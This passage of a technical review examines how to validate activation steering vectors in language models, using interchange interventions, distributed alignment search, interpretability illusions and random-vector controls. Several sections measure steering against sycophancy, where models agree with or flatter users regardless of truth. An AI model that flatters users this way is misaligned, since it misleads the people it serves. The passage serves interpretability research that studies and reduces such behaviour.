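| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Devil's advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

On average, the three roles had 68% of the sycophancy vector's effect on the margin in Gemma and 98% in Qwen, though nobody chose their prompts with sycophancy in mind.

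Qwen's 98% is less impressive than Gemma's 68%. In Gemma, the effects of the ten random vectors had a standard deviation of 0.15, and all three roles were more than two standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen, the standard deviation was 0.91. If the effects of random vectors follow a normal distribution, about one in seven would lower the margin as much as the judge vector did. Even the sycophancy vector was only about one standard deviation beyond random vectors applied at the same coefficient. Before steering, Qwen agreed with the user 84% of the time, and many kinds of disturbance seem to reduce the margin.

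Results for two roles that Kelkar and colleagues left out of the main comparison, the scientist and the contrarian, support the same conclusion. Steering towards either role reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but in Qwen negative coefficients, which steer away from the role, worked best. Steering Qwen away from the contrarian lowered the margin by 2.28, more than the sycophancy vector did. Either "contrarian" is a poor name for that vector in Qwen, or the direction of steering matters less there than its size.

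The role vectors hardly resemble the sycophancy vector. Their cosines with it were between −0.17 and 0.17 in both models. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that a small shared part could still have a large effect, but this can't easily explain the results in Gemma. The sycophancy vector points towards agreement, and the skeptic and judge vectors had slightly positive cosines with it (0.06 and 0.09), so the part they share with it should have made the model more sycophantic. In Qwen, the skeptic's cosine was −0.10, so the shared part pushed away from sycophancy, but with only a tenth of the sycophancy vector's strength. If effects are proportional to the push, that accounts for about 0.2 of the 1.82.

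Steering towards agreeable roles didn't have the opposite effect. In Gemma, steering towards the peacekeeper, pacifist and collaborator changed the margin by −0.05, +0.10 and +0.05, respectively. Qwen agreed so often before steering that it is a poor test of whether sycophancy can be increased. Kelkar and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is better understood as a property of the persona the model adopts than as a single direction.

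Kelkar and colleagues' results count against a single direction, but much of the reason for the low cosines may be how the vectors were made. The usual sycophancy vector comes from the activation at the letter of a multiple-choice answer, while the role vectors are averages over whole conversational replies. That difference in format was enough to make Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors nearly orthogonal. A sycophancy vector built from free-form replies, like Anthropic's, might have been closer to the role vectors, but Kelkar and colleagues didn't include one.

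*Playing Devil's Advocate* does test whether the roles made the model contradict everyone, by giving Qwen eight true claims, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and eight false ones. In the paper's first version, the judge vector scored 14 out of 16, the skeptic 13 and the sycophancy vector only 9, so the roles seemed to preserve accuracy better when the user was right. But those scores came from keyword matching, which had counted a response agreeing that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging. When an AI reviewer reread the saved responses, the judge, the skeptic, the sycophancy vector and the unsteered model all scored 16. The devil's advocate scored 13, with three responses unclear. The revised paper withdraws the claim that the roles preserve accuracy better than the sycophancy vector, but the conference abstract still makes it.

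The philosophical questions can't show whether the model became more honest. They have no agreed answers, so the test counts any move away from the user's opinion as an improvement, and a model that merely tended to disagree would score well. The tone of a reply can also change a lot without the decision changing. In one example, the user wrote as John Locke and defended the view that knowledge comes from experience. Unsteered Gemma began with flattery and agreed. With the skeptic vector, its written reply opened with respectful disagreement and raised objections about innate knowledge, but Gemma still made the same choice between the two answers.

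## What causal abstraction tests can show

A skeptic vector reduced sycophancy about as well as a sycophancy vector that it hardly resembled, so researchers can't tell from a change in behaviour which direction the model itself uses. To find out whether the cautious prompt works through the caution vector, a researcher has to test for mediation with the prompt in place. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that calling a steering vector the model's representation of a concept is a claim about a causal variable inside the model, and that successful steering isn't enough to establish that claim.

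Causal abstraction makes such a claim precise enough to test. The researcher writes down a simple causal model and names the part of the network that should correspond to each of its variables. She then checks whether changing each part has the effect the causal model predicts for changing the matching variable.

### A causal model of the adviser

For the adviser, the causal model needs only two arrows. The prompt sets the disposition, and the disposition and the question together set the behaviour:

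prompt → disposition

disposition, question → behaviour

If the disposition is either cautious or reckless, the second arrow is a small table:

| Disposition | Savings and the restaurant | Capital of France |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Keep the money | Paris |
| Reckless | Invest it all | Paris |

In this model, the prompt affects behaviour only through the disposition. So if the prompt is "You are a reckless adviser" but the disposition is set to cautious, the advice should be to keep the money. If the network stores the disposition along v, then setting the activation's component along v to its cautious value should have the same effect, even though the reckless prompt is still there.

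### Swapping one component

An interchange intervention carries out this test with two inputs. The base is the input whose output the researcher will observe, and the source supplies the new value. She runs both, then replaces the base's component along v with the source's:

h' = h(base) + ((h(source) − h(base))·u) u

Here u is v divided by its length. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula for its experiments on syntax.

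In the two-axis example, v = (2, 1.5) and u = (0.8, 0.6). The restaurant question's activation is (5, 0.25) under the reckless prompt and (7, 1.75) under the cautious one, so the readings along u are 4.15 and 6.65. With the reckless input as the base, the swap adds 2.5u, which is (2, 1.5), and the activation becomes (7, 1.75). Suppose the later layers produce advice to keep the money whenever the value on the caution axis is above 6. The swap then changes the advice, as the causal model predicts.

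Steering adds αv for whatever α the researcher chooses, so the resulting activation may be one that no input produces. A swap inserts only a value that the network reached on a real input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) note this in *MIB* as an argument for this kind of test. However, the combination of the swapped value with the rest of the base activation can still be unnatural.

### Ten swaps

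Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. Suppose the researcher tries ten, where "risky question" means the restaurant, the two medicines or the database:

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless prompt, risky question | Cautious prompt, same question | Cautious advice | 3 of 3 |
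| Cautious prompt, risky question | Reckless prompt, same question | Reckless advice | 3 of 3 |
| Reckless prompt, restaurant | Cautious prompt, capital of France | Cautious advice | 0 of 2 |
| Cautious prompt, capital of France | Reckless prompt, restaurant | Paris | 2 of 2 |

The accuracy is 8/10, or 0.8. The two failures follow from the toy numbers. Under the cautious prompt, the question about France sits at (1, 1.75), which gives a reading of only 1.85. Putting that reading into the restaurant activation moves it from (5, 0.25) to (3.16, −1.13), which is even less cautious than before. (It is also slightly below the range of style that any prompt produced in the earlier example.)

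So the component along v depends on the question as well as the disposition. The difference in means did not show the question's effect because both sides of the subtraction used the same questions. The effect reappears when the component is swapped between two different questions.

The two successes on the capital of France are weak evidence, because the model would probably have answered "Paris" after any small change. A vector that did nothing would score 2 out of 10. Mueller and colleagues address this problem in a task about cities, where half the swaps should change the answer and half shouldn't. Reporting results for the two kinds of swap separately would also help.

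Ten swaps are also far too few. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives a simple bound on the error. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy from n randomly drawn swaps is within

√(ln(40) / 2n)

of the true value. For ten swaps that is ±0.43. An exact binomial calculation is tighter, but still gives a range of about 0.44 to 0.97. Getting the simple bound down to ±0.05 takes 738 swaps.

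Even then, the bound assumes that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. If she keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good, she needs a wider interval. One of Asiaee's formulas for this case gives ±0.11 at 738 swaps, and a more elaborate method needed 10 to 30 times fewer swaps in the experiments. The accuracy also applies only to the kind of swap she sampled, so a score from same-question swaps doesn't measure accuracy on swaps between questions.

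### A swap that separates caution from hedging

The mixed vector passed all six same-question swaps because the original prompts change caution and style together. Their activations differ only along v, so the swap copies the source's entire activation, including the hedging.

To expose the confound, the source has to be cautious and blunt, and the base reckless and hedged. The prompts might be "You are a cautious adviser. Never hedge" and "You are a reckless adviser. Qualify everything you say". If they work as intended, the restaurant question sits at (7, 0.25) under the first and (5, 1.75) under the second. This is what a swap along each of three vectors would do:

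| Vector | Base activation after the swap | Advice | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure caution | (7, 1.75) | Keep the money | As hedged as before |
| Mixed, (2, 1.5) | (5.56, 2.17) | Invest it all | More hedged than before |
| Pure style | (5, 0.25) | Invest it all | Blunt |

Only the pure caution vector gives the predicted advice. The mixed vector also makes the reply more hedged, although the source was blunt. This side effect helps identify the mixed vector, which might still produce the predicted advice in a real model. If the threshold for cautious advice were 5.5 instead of 6, the mixed vector would pass, and only the added hedging would show that it was mixed. The researcher should therefore score what the model recommends separately from how it phrases the recommendation.

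### Learning a direction from swaps

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction along which swaps produce the outputs the causal model predicts, instead of testing a vector computed from averages. To find a single direction, it starts with a random one, performs swaps along it on many pairs of inputs, and compares the outputs with the causal model's predictions. It then adjusts the direction by gradient descent to make the predicted outputs more probable, keeping the network's weights fixed.

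If a variable needs several directions, the method learns a rotation of the whole activation space, swaps the first k coordinates of the rotated activations and rotates the result back. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses this method to study how models choose pronouns, and describes a "boundless" version that also learns k.

If the training pairs include blunt caution and hedged recklessness, a direction that includes hedging should fit them less well. In the toy example, the search should therefore move from (2, 1.5) towards the pure caution axis. A difference in means would need prompts balanced in the same way to do this.

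Mueller and colleagues built MIB partly to compare ways of locating causal variables. One test concerns the carried 1 in addition. For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the causal model carries a 1 and the answer is 42. For 30 + 47, it carries nothing. If a researcher replaces the first sum's carry with the second's, the answer should become 32. A general disturbance is unlikely to produce exactly that answer.

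The table shows the percentage interchange intervention accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B for this variable and two others. The first number is the average over layers, and the number in brackets is the accuracy at the best layer.

| What the method swaps | Position of the right option in a science question | Carried 1 | Country of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
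| Selected entries of the activation | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| The whole activation | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

Distributed alignment search did best overall. Mueller and colleagues don't find this surprising, since it is the only one of these methods that learns its directions from the causal model. The others, at most, use the causal model to select among existing directions. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary entries of the activation, even though researchers train autoencoders to find meaningful directions.

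The carry results are weak. About a quarter of those swaps shouldn't change the answer, so an intervention that does nothing scores about 25%. Mueller and colleagues report that Gemma 2 2B scored at chance, and suggest that the models may have no carry variable or may store it in a form that these methods can't find. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports lower figures from a stricter test, in which every swap had to change the answer to one exact number. The boundless method succeeded on 1.6% of 64 held-out pairs in one version of a model and 12.5% in another. People learn to add by carrying, but a network that adds correctly may do something else. The hypothesis that a prompt sets a disposition, which then sets behaviour, could likewise misdescribe what a model does.

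### From exact answers to dispositions

Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with exact answers, such as arithmetic, syntax, pronouns and facts about cities. None of these studies reports interchange intervention accuracy for a character trait, so there is little basis for deciding what score would be good for a trait such as caution.

*K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the topic by intervening on a persona through the keys and values that attention heads use. Some interventions brought the model's internal representations about equally close to the persona's but had different effects on the model's vocabulary and on markers of the persona. Similar activations are therefore not enough to predict how a persona will show up in the text. However, the study mostly measured how the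 persona talks, and its claims cover only one set of tests. Ghosh tested mediation more directly by removing the truth directions under a historical persona, though this deleted a component instead of swapping it.

A disposition lets us predict the kind of reply but not the exact reply, which is part of the difficulty. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that current methods work only for behaviours for which someone can write an explicit algorithm. Their alternative requires a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change them. The target comes from the probabilities the model gives those answers on the source input. For the adviser, the list could be "keep" and "invest", and after the swap the model should divide its probability between them as it did on the source.

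This detail matters when the model doesn't behave as it should. Muratore and Mathis trained directions on science questions in Gemma 2 2B and tested them on 111 pairs where the model had answered the source question wrongly. With directions trained on the model's own answers, swapping made the base follow the source's answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for directions trained on the correct answers. A researcher studying the cautious prompt should likewise train on the advice the prompted model gives, even where a careful person would disagree with it.

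They acknowledge that for more abstract variables it may be hard to find a clean list of answers that covers most of what the model might say. The answers "keep" and "invest" work for one question about savings, but a judge would need to classify the advice in a paragraph about medicines.

A failed swap is also harder to interpret when the reply is long. In the arithmetic task, the answer comes straight after the swap. In a reply of a hundred words, the attention heads can attend to "You are a reckless adviser" again at every token, so a swap at one token may fail because the prompt acted later by another route. The researcher could run the same partial reply under both prompts, as Heyman and Vandeputte did, and swap the component along v at every token. Failure would then be stronger evidence against the vector.

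### The size of a natural change

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared swaps and steering directly. They began with a case where an edit changes something the model later uses. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to read a list of moves and write down the state after each one. Each state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal representation of this bit but left the written token unchanged.

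If the model used the edited bit, it should have applied the next move to the edited state. It did so on 80% of test items in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. Changing the next move changed the result to match, so the edit had supplied a state for the model to work from, not just an answer. A disposition should pass the same kind of test. One change to the caution component should produce "keep the money" for the restaurant and "ask a pharmacist" for the medicines, even though the vector contains nothing about either.

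They then steered the same model with a function vector built from attention heads. It produced the intended next state on 64% of held-out examples, nearly as often as the edit. But its cosine similarity with the corresponding edit was only 0.25, and at most 13% of its squared length lay in the directions that stored the bit. A researcher who looked only at the outputs might have thought the two interventions did the same thing.

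They also measured the size of the steering in two ordinary word tasks. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, with the answers either in the right places or shuffled. The difference in the final token's activation between these two versions is the natural change, the one the examples themselves produce. In Qwen, the vector for turning present tense into past was 77 times as long as the median natural change. In Llama, the vector for translating English into Spanish was 26 times as long.

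At that size, the vectors produced 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the final token's activation at the chosen layer and every later one. Replacing it at the chosen layer alone produced less than 2%, and steering at the natural size had about as little effect. So the large vectors did not work by recreating the state that the examples produce at that layer. In Qwen, steering in several other directions at the same size also worked.

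These ratios probably don't apply to persona vectors. A function vector is a sum of the outputs of heads from different layers. Shih and colleagues multiplied theirs by 15 and 10 and added them fairly early in the model, and they chose these settings because steering worked well there. A difference-in-means vector with a coefficient of 1 is, by definition, as long as the difference between the two average activations. The comparison is still worth making for any vector, because noise, a different readout position or a large coefficient can each make the added vector larger than any change the prompt makes to the activations.

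Small edits can also work well. Muratore and Mathis trained a method that writes a requested answer into the model without a source input. They limited each edit to roughly the size of the largest changes that swaps produced at the same place. With this limit, Gemma 2 2B gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time on multiple-choice questions and 63.7% of the time on the carry task, where guessing would give 50%. So if an edit has to be huge to work, the researcher may have the wrong direction or the wrong layer.

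### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that steers well at a natural size isn't the only one that would. For a small push, the change in the model's output is approximately proportional to the push:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Here o(h) is the list of scores for the next token, and J is a table of how much each score changes when each entry of the activation changes. Suppose the output ignores some direction n, so that Jn = 0. Then

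J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

and v + n has the same first-order effect as v. So does v plus any multiple of n, which gives infinitely many vectors that steering can't tell apart.

Two vectors can have the same effect on a model's output without pointing in similar directions. If the toy example had a third axis that later layers ignore, the vectors (2, 1.5, 0) and (2, 1.5, 7) would have the same effect on the output but a cosine similarity of only 0.34. This may be one reason researchers find dissimilar vectors for the same trait.

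*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) makes this argument formally. The argument requires a direction that has no effect on the output for any input. A vocabulary has many more tokens than an activation has entries, so J could in principle respond to every direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect that in practice it responds to far fewer. But a direction with almost no effect doesn't meet the argument's requirement, and a large coefficient can make its effect noticeable.

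Their experiments are less convincing than the proof. They built vectors for formality, politeness and humour in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, each from 50 pairs of prompts. They then mixed in a random vector at right angles to the original, keeping the total length about the same, and compared the steered texts. Trait scores differed by an average of only 0.08 standard deviations in Qwen and 0.10 in Llama.

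But they also steered with the random vector alone, and it scored 96% to 101% as high as the original. The theorem doesn't predict this. A direction that doesn't affect the output should do nothing by itself, and a random direction isn't guaranteed to be one of those. Most likely, steering barely affected the scores, which came from counting formal, polite or humorous markers and similar features. Raj's finding that trait vectors had much larger effects than random ones supports this explanation. The experiments therefore don't show how much real steering vectors can vary without losing their effect.

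Venkatesh and Kurapath list four conditions under which a unique vector would exist, but they leave testing them to future work:

- **Independence.** The traits vary independently of each other and combine linearly. Caution and hedging usually occur together, so ordinary prompts violate this.
- **Sparsity.** The true vector has only a few non-zero entries, and the researcher observes its effect on many outputs. There is no obvious reason to expect this of caution.
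- **Several environments.** The trait stays the same across settings while the incidental features change. Prompts for blunt caution and hedged caution would be two such settings.
- **Consistency across layers.** The vector at one layer predicts the vector at the next. A hedging vector could satisfy this as easily as a caution vector.

The third looks the most useful for the adviser because it is the only one a researcher can bring about by writing better prompts.

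Swaps can sometimes distinguish between vectors when steering can't. Suppose the third axis is the same under the cautious and reckless prompts. A swap along (2, 1.5, 0) raises caution from 5 to 7, as before. A swap along (2, 1.5, 7) raises it only to 5.23, because most of that vector points along the third axis, where the two prompts don't differ. This increase is too small to change the advice, so the second vector fails the test.

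### A swap that works through an unused route

A successful swap can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) describes an illusion that arises when a direction combines one part that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output with another that affects the output but doesn't normally differ between the inputs.

This example uses two new axes. Position on the first depends on which prompt the model received, but later layers don't use it. Moving along the second would make the advice more cautious, but its value is 0 under both prompts. The reckless input is at (0, 0) and the cautious one at (2, 0). The cautious prompt does change the advice, but through a mechanism that involves neither axis.

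Swapping along either axis alone does nothing, because later layers don't use the first and both inputs have the same value on the second. But suppose we swap along the diagonal between them, u = (1, 1)/√2. The inputs' projections onto u differ by √2, so the swap adds √2 u, which is (1, 1). This raises the value on the second axis from 0 to 1, which may make the advice more cautious through a route that neither prompt uses.

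The swap produced a value on the second axis that neither input had, even though both readings along the diagonal came from real inputs. Makelov and colleagues found this in real models, both in a task about who receives an object and in factual recall. They conclude that a successful swap needs support from other evidence about how the model works.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the definition of the illusion is too broad, since even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop distributed alignment search, is an author of both papers. The dispute is largely about how often the problem occurs and what should count as an illusion. The arithmetic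 above shows that the problem can occur, and Muratore and Mathis list it as a limitation of their own method.

The danger is greater for learned directions than for differences in means. Distributed alignment search looks for any direction that makes the swaps succeed, and in this example the diagonal does. The difference in means would be (2, 0), since values on the second axis cancel. It would correctly fail the swap test, because that direction doesn't affect the advice. If a learned caution direction passes where the difference in means fails, it may be either a better direction or an illusion. The researcher can check whether the swap moves the activation to values that no prompt produces.

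### Why the map has to be simple

Distributed alignment search works only if a rotation of the activations is enough to expose the variable. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function from activations to variables, and a nonlinear function might reveal a disposition that no direction captures.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it, so the test can't distinguish between these algorithms. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always lead to different activations, and that at every layer some activation leads to each possible output.

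The reason is that the map can act like a lookup table. Each activation identifies the input that produced it, so a complicated enough map can recover both inputs, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. This is possible even if the network has no internal variable of the right kind.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used a task in which a sentence mentions two people, one gives something to the other, and the language model has to name the recipient. The causal model had one internal variable for the order of the names. With a flexible map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% in language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. With a rotation, it came close to 100% only in the fully trained model, and during training it roughly followed the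 language model's accuracy on the task.

These maps generalised to new sentences but failed when the test used names that weren't in the training data. A researcher testing caution should therefore hold out whole topics and prompt wordings, not just some of the questions. She should also run the same search on a model with random weights, because a good score for "caution" there would come from the search and not from anything the model had learned.

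Any claim that a swap has found a variable therefore depends heavily on restricting the map to be linear. A single fixed vector is about as simple as a map can be, so if it passes a demanding set of swaps, the map itself is unlikely to have produced the result. If it fails, the model may still represent caution nonlinearly, but allowing nonlinear maps makes success much easier to obtain and much harder to interpret. Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how complex a map to allow, and suggest deciding case by case.

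### Finding the inputs where an abstraction holds

An accuracy of 0.8 could mean that every swap is slightly unreliable, or that the causal model is right for some inputs and wrong for others. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) separate these cases. They connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions. Then they look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it.

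They first tried this on a small model trained to work out whether "(A and B) or C" is true. When they swapped the variable representing the final answer between inputs, at an early position, accuracy was about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, one where "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C, and one where "A and B" was always true. Swaps worked within each group but not between them, so the direction they had labelled "the answer" missed the distinction between the groups. When they added a variable for "A and B" and repeated the procedure, they recovered the rest of the model's reasoning.

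For the adviser, the method might put the risky questions in one group and the question about the capital of France in another. That would suggest adding a variable for how risky the question is, and swapping only the part of the reading that comes from the prompt. To isolate that part, the researcher subtracts each question's reading without a system prompt from its reading with one. The cautious prompt raises the France question's reading from 0.6 to 1.85, a gain of 1.25. The restaurant question's reading without a prompt is 5.4, and adding 1.25 gives 6.65, exactly its reading under the cautious prompt.

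Both failed swaps now succeed, and the score rises to ten out of ten. But the direction is still (2, 1.5), so each successful swap towards caution also adds hedging.

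## How to validate a vector taken from a prompt

To justify calling a vector "caution", a researcher needs tests that would give different results if the vector represented something else, such as hedging. She should fix the vector, the layer and the coefficient before running the tests. Otherwise she can keep adjusting all three until the results look good.

### Paraphrases and new formats

The vector might depend on the exact words of its prompts. To check, she can build a second vector from paraphrases, such as "Think about what could go wrong before you recommend anything", and compare how each vector changes the model's advice. The cosine similarity between them matters less, because quite different vectors can steer towards the same trait.

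Changing the format is a harder test. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) built vectors from questions about whether a behaviour is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vectors fixed and gave the letters new meanings. A vector towards "expected" should now push the model towards whichever letter means "expected". If the vector encodes only the letter, it will still push the model towards C.

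The vectors mostly favoured the old letter over the old meaning. In the original format, they shifted the log probability of the target answer relative to the other by an average of 4.6. Over five ways of reassigning the letters, the average shift was 3.4 towards the old letter and only 0.3 towards the old meaning. Vectors read before the answer options appeared had almost no effect on the old letters, so much of the problem came from where the vectors were read. On a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, however, the vectors followed the meaning, so each vector needs its own test.

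To catch a vector that only pushes the adviser towards "no", the researcher can reword half of the questions so that the careful answer is "yes". She can also ask for a percentage instead of a yes or no.

### One confound at a time

Paraphrases don't help with a confound that every wording shares. If all the cautious prompts also make the model hedge, a researcher needs prompts that vary caution and hedging separately.

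Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, faced a similar confound in a vector for explaining things by analogy. Half of the prompts asked for a technical explanation of a concept and the other half for an analogy. A judge scored Gemma 2 9B's explanations from 1 to 5 for analogy, fluency and relevance. The harmonic mean of the three scores rose from 3.22 without steering to 3.94 with the vector, but stayed at about 3.22 with random vectors of the same length.

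But explanations by analogy are usually less technical, so the vector might just have made the text simpler. Xu tested this by adding the vector while the model answered creative-writing requests. The replies contained more analogies, grew from 49 to 57 tokens and stayed fluent. Xu takes this as evidence that the vector does more than simplify, but the evidence is weak because simple explanations are often longer than technical ones. Two more kinds of prompt would separate analogy from simplicity directly, one asking for a simple explanation without an analogy and the other for a technical explanation with one.

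Xu found another confound. At a coefficient of 2, Gemma repeated the word "imagine" up to 40 times in a reply. The part of the vector along the model's output direction for that word made up about 10% of the vector's length. Removing this direction and those for a few related words cut the repetition by 92% and shortened the vector by only 1% to 5%. What remains of the vector could still include simplicity or friendliness, neither of which lies along the direction for a single word, so Xu's conclusion that at least 90% of the vector is about the meaning of analogy doesn't follow.

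Small parts of a vector can also have large effects. A part with 10% of the length, and so only 1% of the squared length, was enough to ruin the text. In Gao and colleagues' vectors, a part with 15% of the squared length produced 96% of the effect on the old letters. A low cosine between the caution vector and a hedging vector therefore doesn't rule out hedging. The researcher has to remove the hedging part and see how the advice changes.

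### Shuffled labels

Any vector built from these prompts by subtraction might have had the same effect. A common control is to randomly choose which member of each pair counts as cautious, then recompute the average. If the labels matter, the new vector should have a much smaller effect.

This control is flawed because flipping some of the pairs can leave the vector's direction unchanged. Suppose three pairs all differ by (2, 1.5), and the researcher flips one of them. The average becomes (0.67, 0.5), which is a third as long but points in the same direction. If she rescales it to the original length to make the comparison fair, she gets the original vector back. Flipping two pairs and rescaling gives the exact opposite vector.

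*SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared an anti-sycophancy vector for Qwen3 14B with 320 shuffled vectors. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the original. Four had a larger effect than the original, but all four pointed in much the same direction as it, with cosines above 0.8.

The standard deviation of these cosines is approximately

A = rms(δᵢ·u) / rms(‖δᵢ‖)

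where δᵢ is the difference in pair i, u is the average difference scaled to length 1, and rms is the square root of the average square. A is close to 1 when all the pairs differ along the same line. The number of pairs doesn't appear in the formula, so collecting more of them doesn't fix the control. In 21 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the standard deviation was never below 0.44.

The problem is probably worse for a caution vector built from a few instructions, because repeating the same instructions makes the differences agree closely. If she leaves the shuffled vectors at their natural length, they might fail just because they are short. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines with the result.

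The average effect of the shuffled vectors can also be misleading. Raj found that it was near zero, but a mix of copies of the original vector and of its opposite could give the same average, because their effects would cancel. The spread of the effects is more informative.

### Many random vectors

Comparing steering only with no steering is not enough to show that an effect depends on the vector's direction, because a random vector can also change the output. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered OLMo 3.1 32B while it wrote stories, using a direction from a probe that predicts whether the next event will change a relationship between characters. They also steered with one random vector of the same length, which lowered the share of relationship events by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Their probe direction did not come from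 contrasting prompts, but the control works the same way for a vector that does.

The choice of baseline affects whether adding or subtracting the probe's direction seems to work better. At the lower of these two strengths, adding it raised the share by 17 points compared with no steering, and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. Compared with the random vector, adding it raised the share by 24 points and subtracting it lowered the share by 18. Another random vector might have given a different result, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that using only one is a limited control.

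The number of random vectors also limits how strong the evidence can be. If B is that number and k of them do at least as well as the real vector, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With one random vector, the p-value can't be lower than 0.5, while with 99 it can reach 0.01. Researchers who use several kinds of control at once need more vectors, because they have to correct for the number of comparisons. Luo and colleagues found that 100 vectors of each kind were too few for their three kinds of control at a 1% threshold, so they used 320.

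Random vectors of the same length may still be too weak a control, because a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjusted the strength of each vector so that all of them changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. They measured this change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

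At matched strength, the random vectors had 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average. None of the 320 matched it, so the real vector's direction mattered. But the direction didn't have to be very precise, since among all the control vectors, those with a cosine of about 0.3 with the real vector had 73% of its effect, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%.

The caution vector in the two-axis example has a cosine of 0.8 with the pure caution axis. If effects fell off around that axis as slowly as Luo and colleagues measured, this mixed vector would have well over 90% of the pure vector's effect, so a large effect would do little to distinguish the two. They measured the falloff for one behaviour at one layer of one model, and did the analysis after seeing the main results, so the exact percentages may not carry over.

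### Unrelated vectors and negative steering

Most random directions correspond to nothing the model normally uses. A vector for politeness or pessimism is a harder test because, like the caution vector, it comes from a real difference between prompts. If a pessimism vector changes the advice as much as the caution vector does, the change is no reason to name the second vector "caution" rather than "pessimism".

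Luo and colleagues' results suggest that such comparisons are harder to pass. They tried random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations varied most. The top 5% of these mixtures had an effect of at least 3.84, compared with 2.35 for ordinary random vectors and 4.23 for the real one. The mixtures had larger effects than ordinary random vectors partly because some pointed in much the same direction as the real vector.

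A comparison vector may have related effects even if its cosine with the vector being tested is low. Raj steered with each of seven behaviour vectors and measured the other six behaviours, taking 1,176 measurements across models and layers. The cosine between two vectors was weakly correlated with the effect of one on the other's behaviour (0.29). When signs were ignored, the correlation was only 0.04, so the size of the cosine predicted almost nothing about the size of the effect. The researcher should therefore use several comparison vectors and choose them by what their prompts mean.

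Subtracting the vector tests whether any disturbance makes the advice more careful. If so, adding and subtracting will have similar effects. Luo and colleagues' vector passed this test, with an effect of 4.23 when they added it and −3.90 when they subtracted it. Xu's also passed, since subtracting it lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41. In a pilot, Jung and colleagues saw a clear failure in Gemma 4 31B. At one strength, adding and subtracting the vector both reduced relationship events, and the judge flagged as degenerate 22 of 30 stories steered in one direction and 29 of 30 steered in the other.

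Negative steering can't tell caution from hedging, however. If more hedging makes the advice more careful, less hedging will probably make it bolder.

### New situations and side effects

The advice might become more careful only on topics like those in the original prompts. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language-processing research, then tested each on the other topic. The effect kept its sign in 14 of 16 conditions but was statistically clear in only nine. When a vector clearly worked on its own topic, it typically kept a little under half of that effect on the other. A researcher who tests the caution vector only on new questions about money will probably overestimate its effect on questions about medicines.

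Testing a vector in new situations is most useful when the rival explanation predicts a different result. For example, a vector against sycophancy might make the model correct mistakes, or it might just make the model disagree. To distinguish these, Luo and colleagues used 64 science facts, each with one user who gets it wrong and another who gets it right. They tested two models with two measures each. All four results improved when the user was wrong, which is what most studies would have reported. But three of the four got worse when the user was right, so the vectors seemed to just make the models disagree.

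The results were different when three people rated free-text replies. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, steering raised the share of replies with the correct fact by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. This looks like real correction of the user's errors, whereas both multiple-choice measures had suggested that steering only made the model disagree with the user. In Qwen3 14B, steering hardly changed the replies. An automatic judge's ratings matched the human ratings too poorly to be useful.

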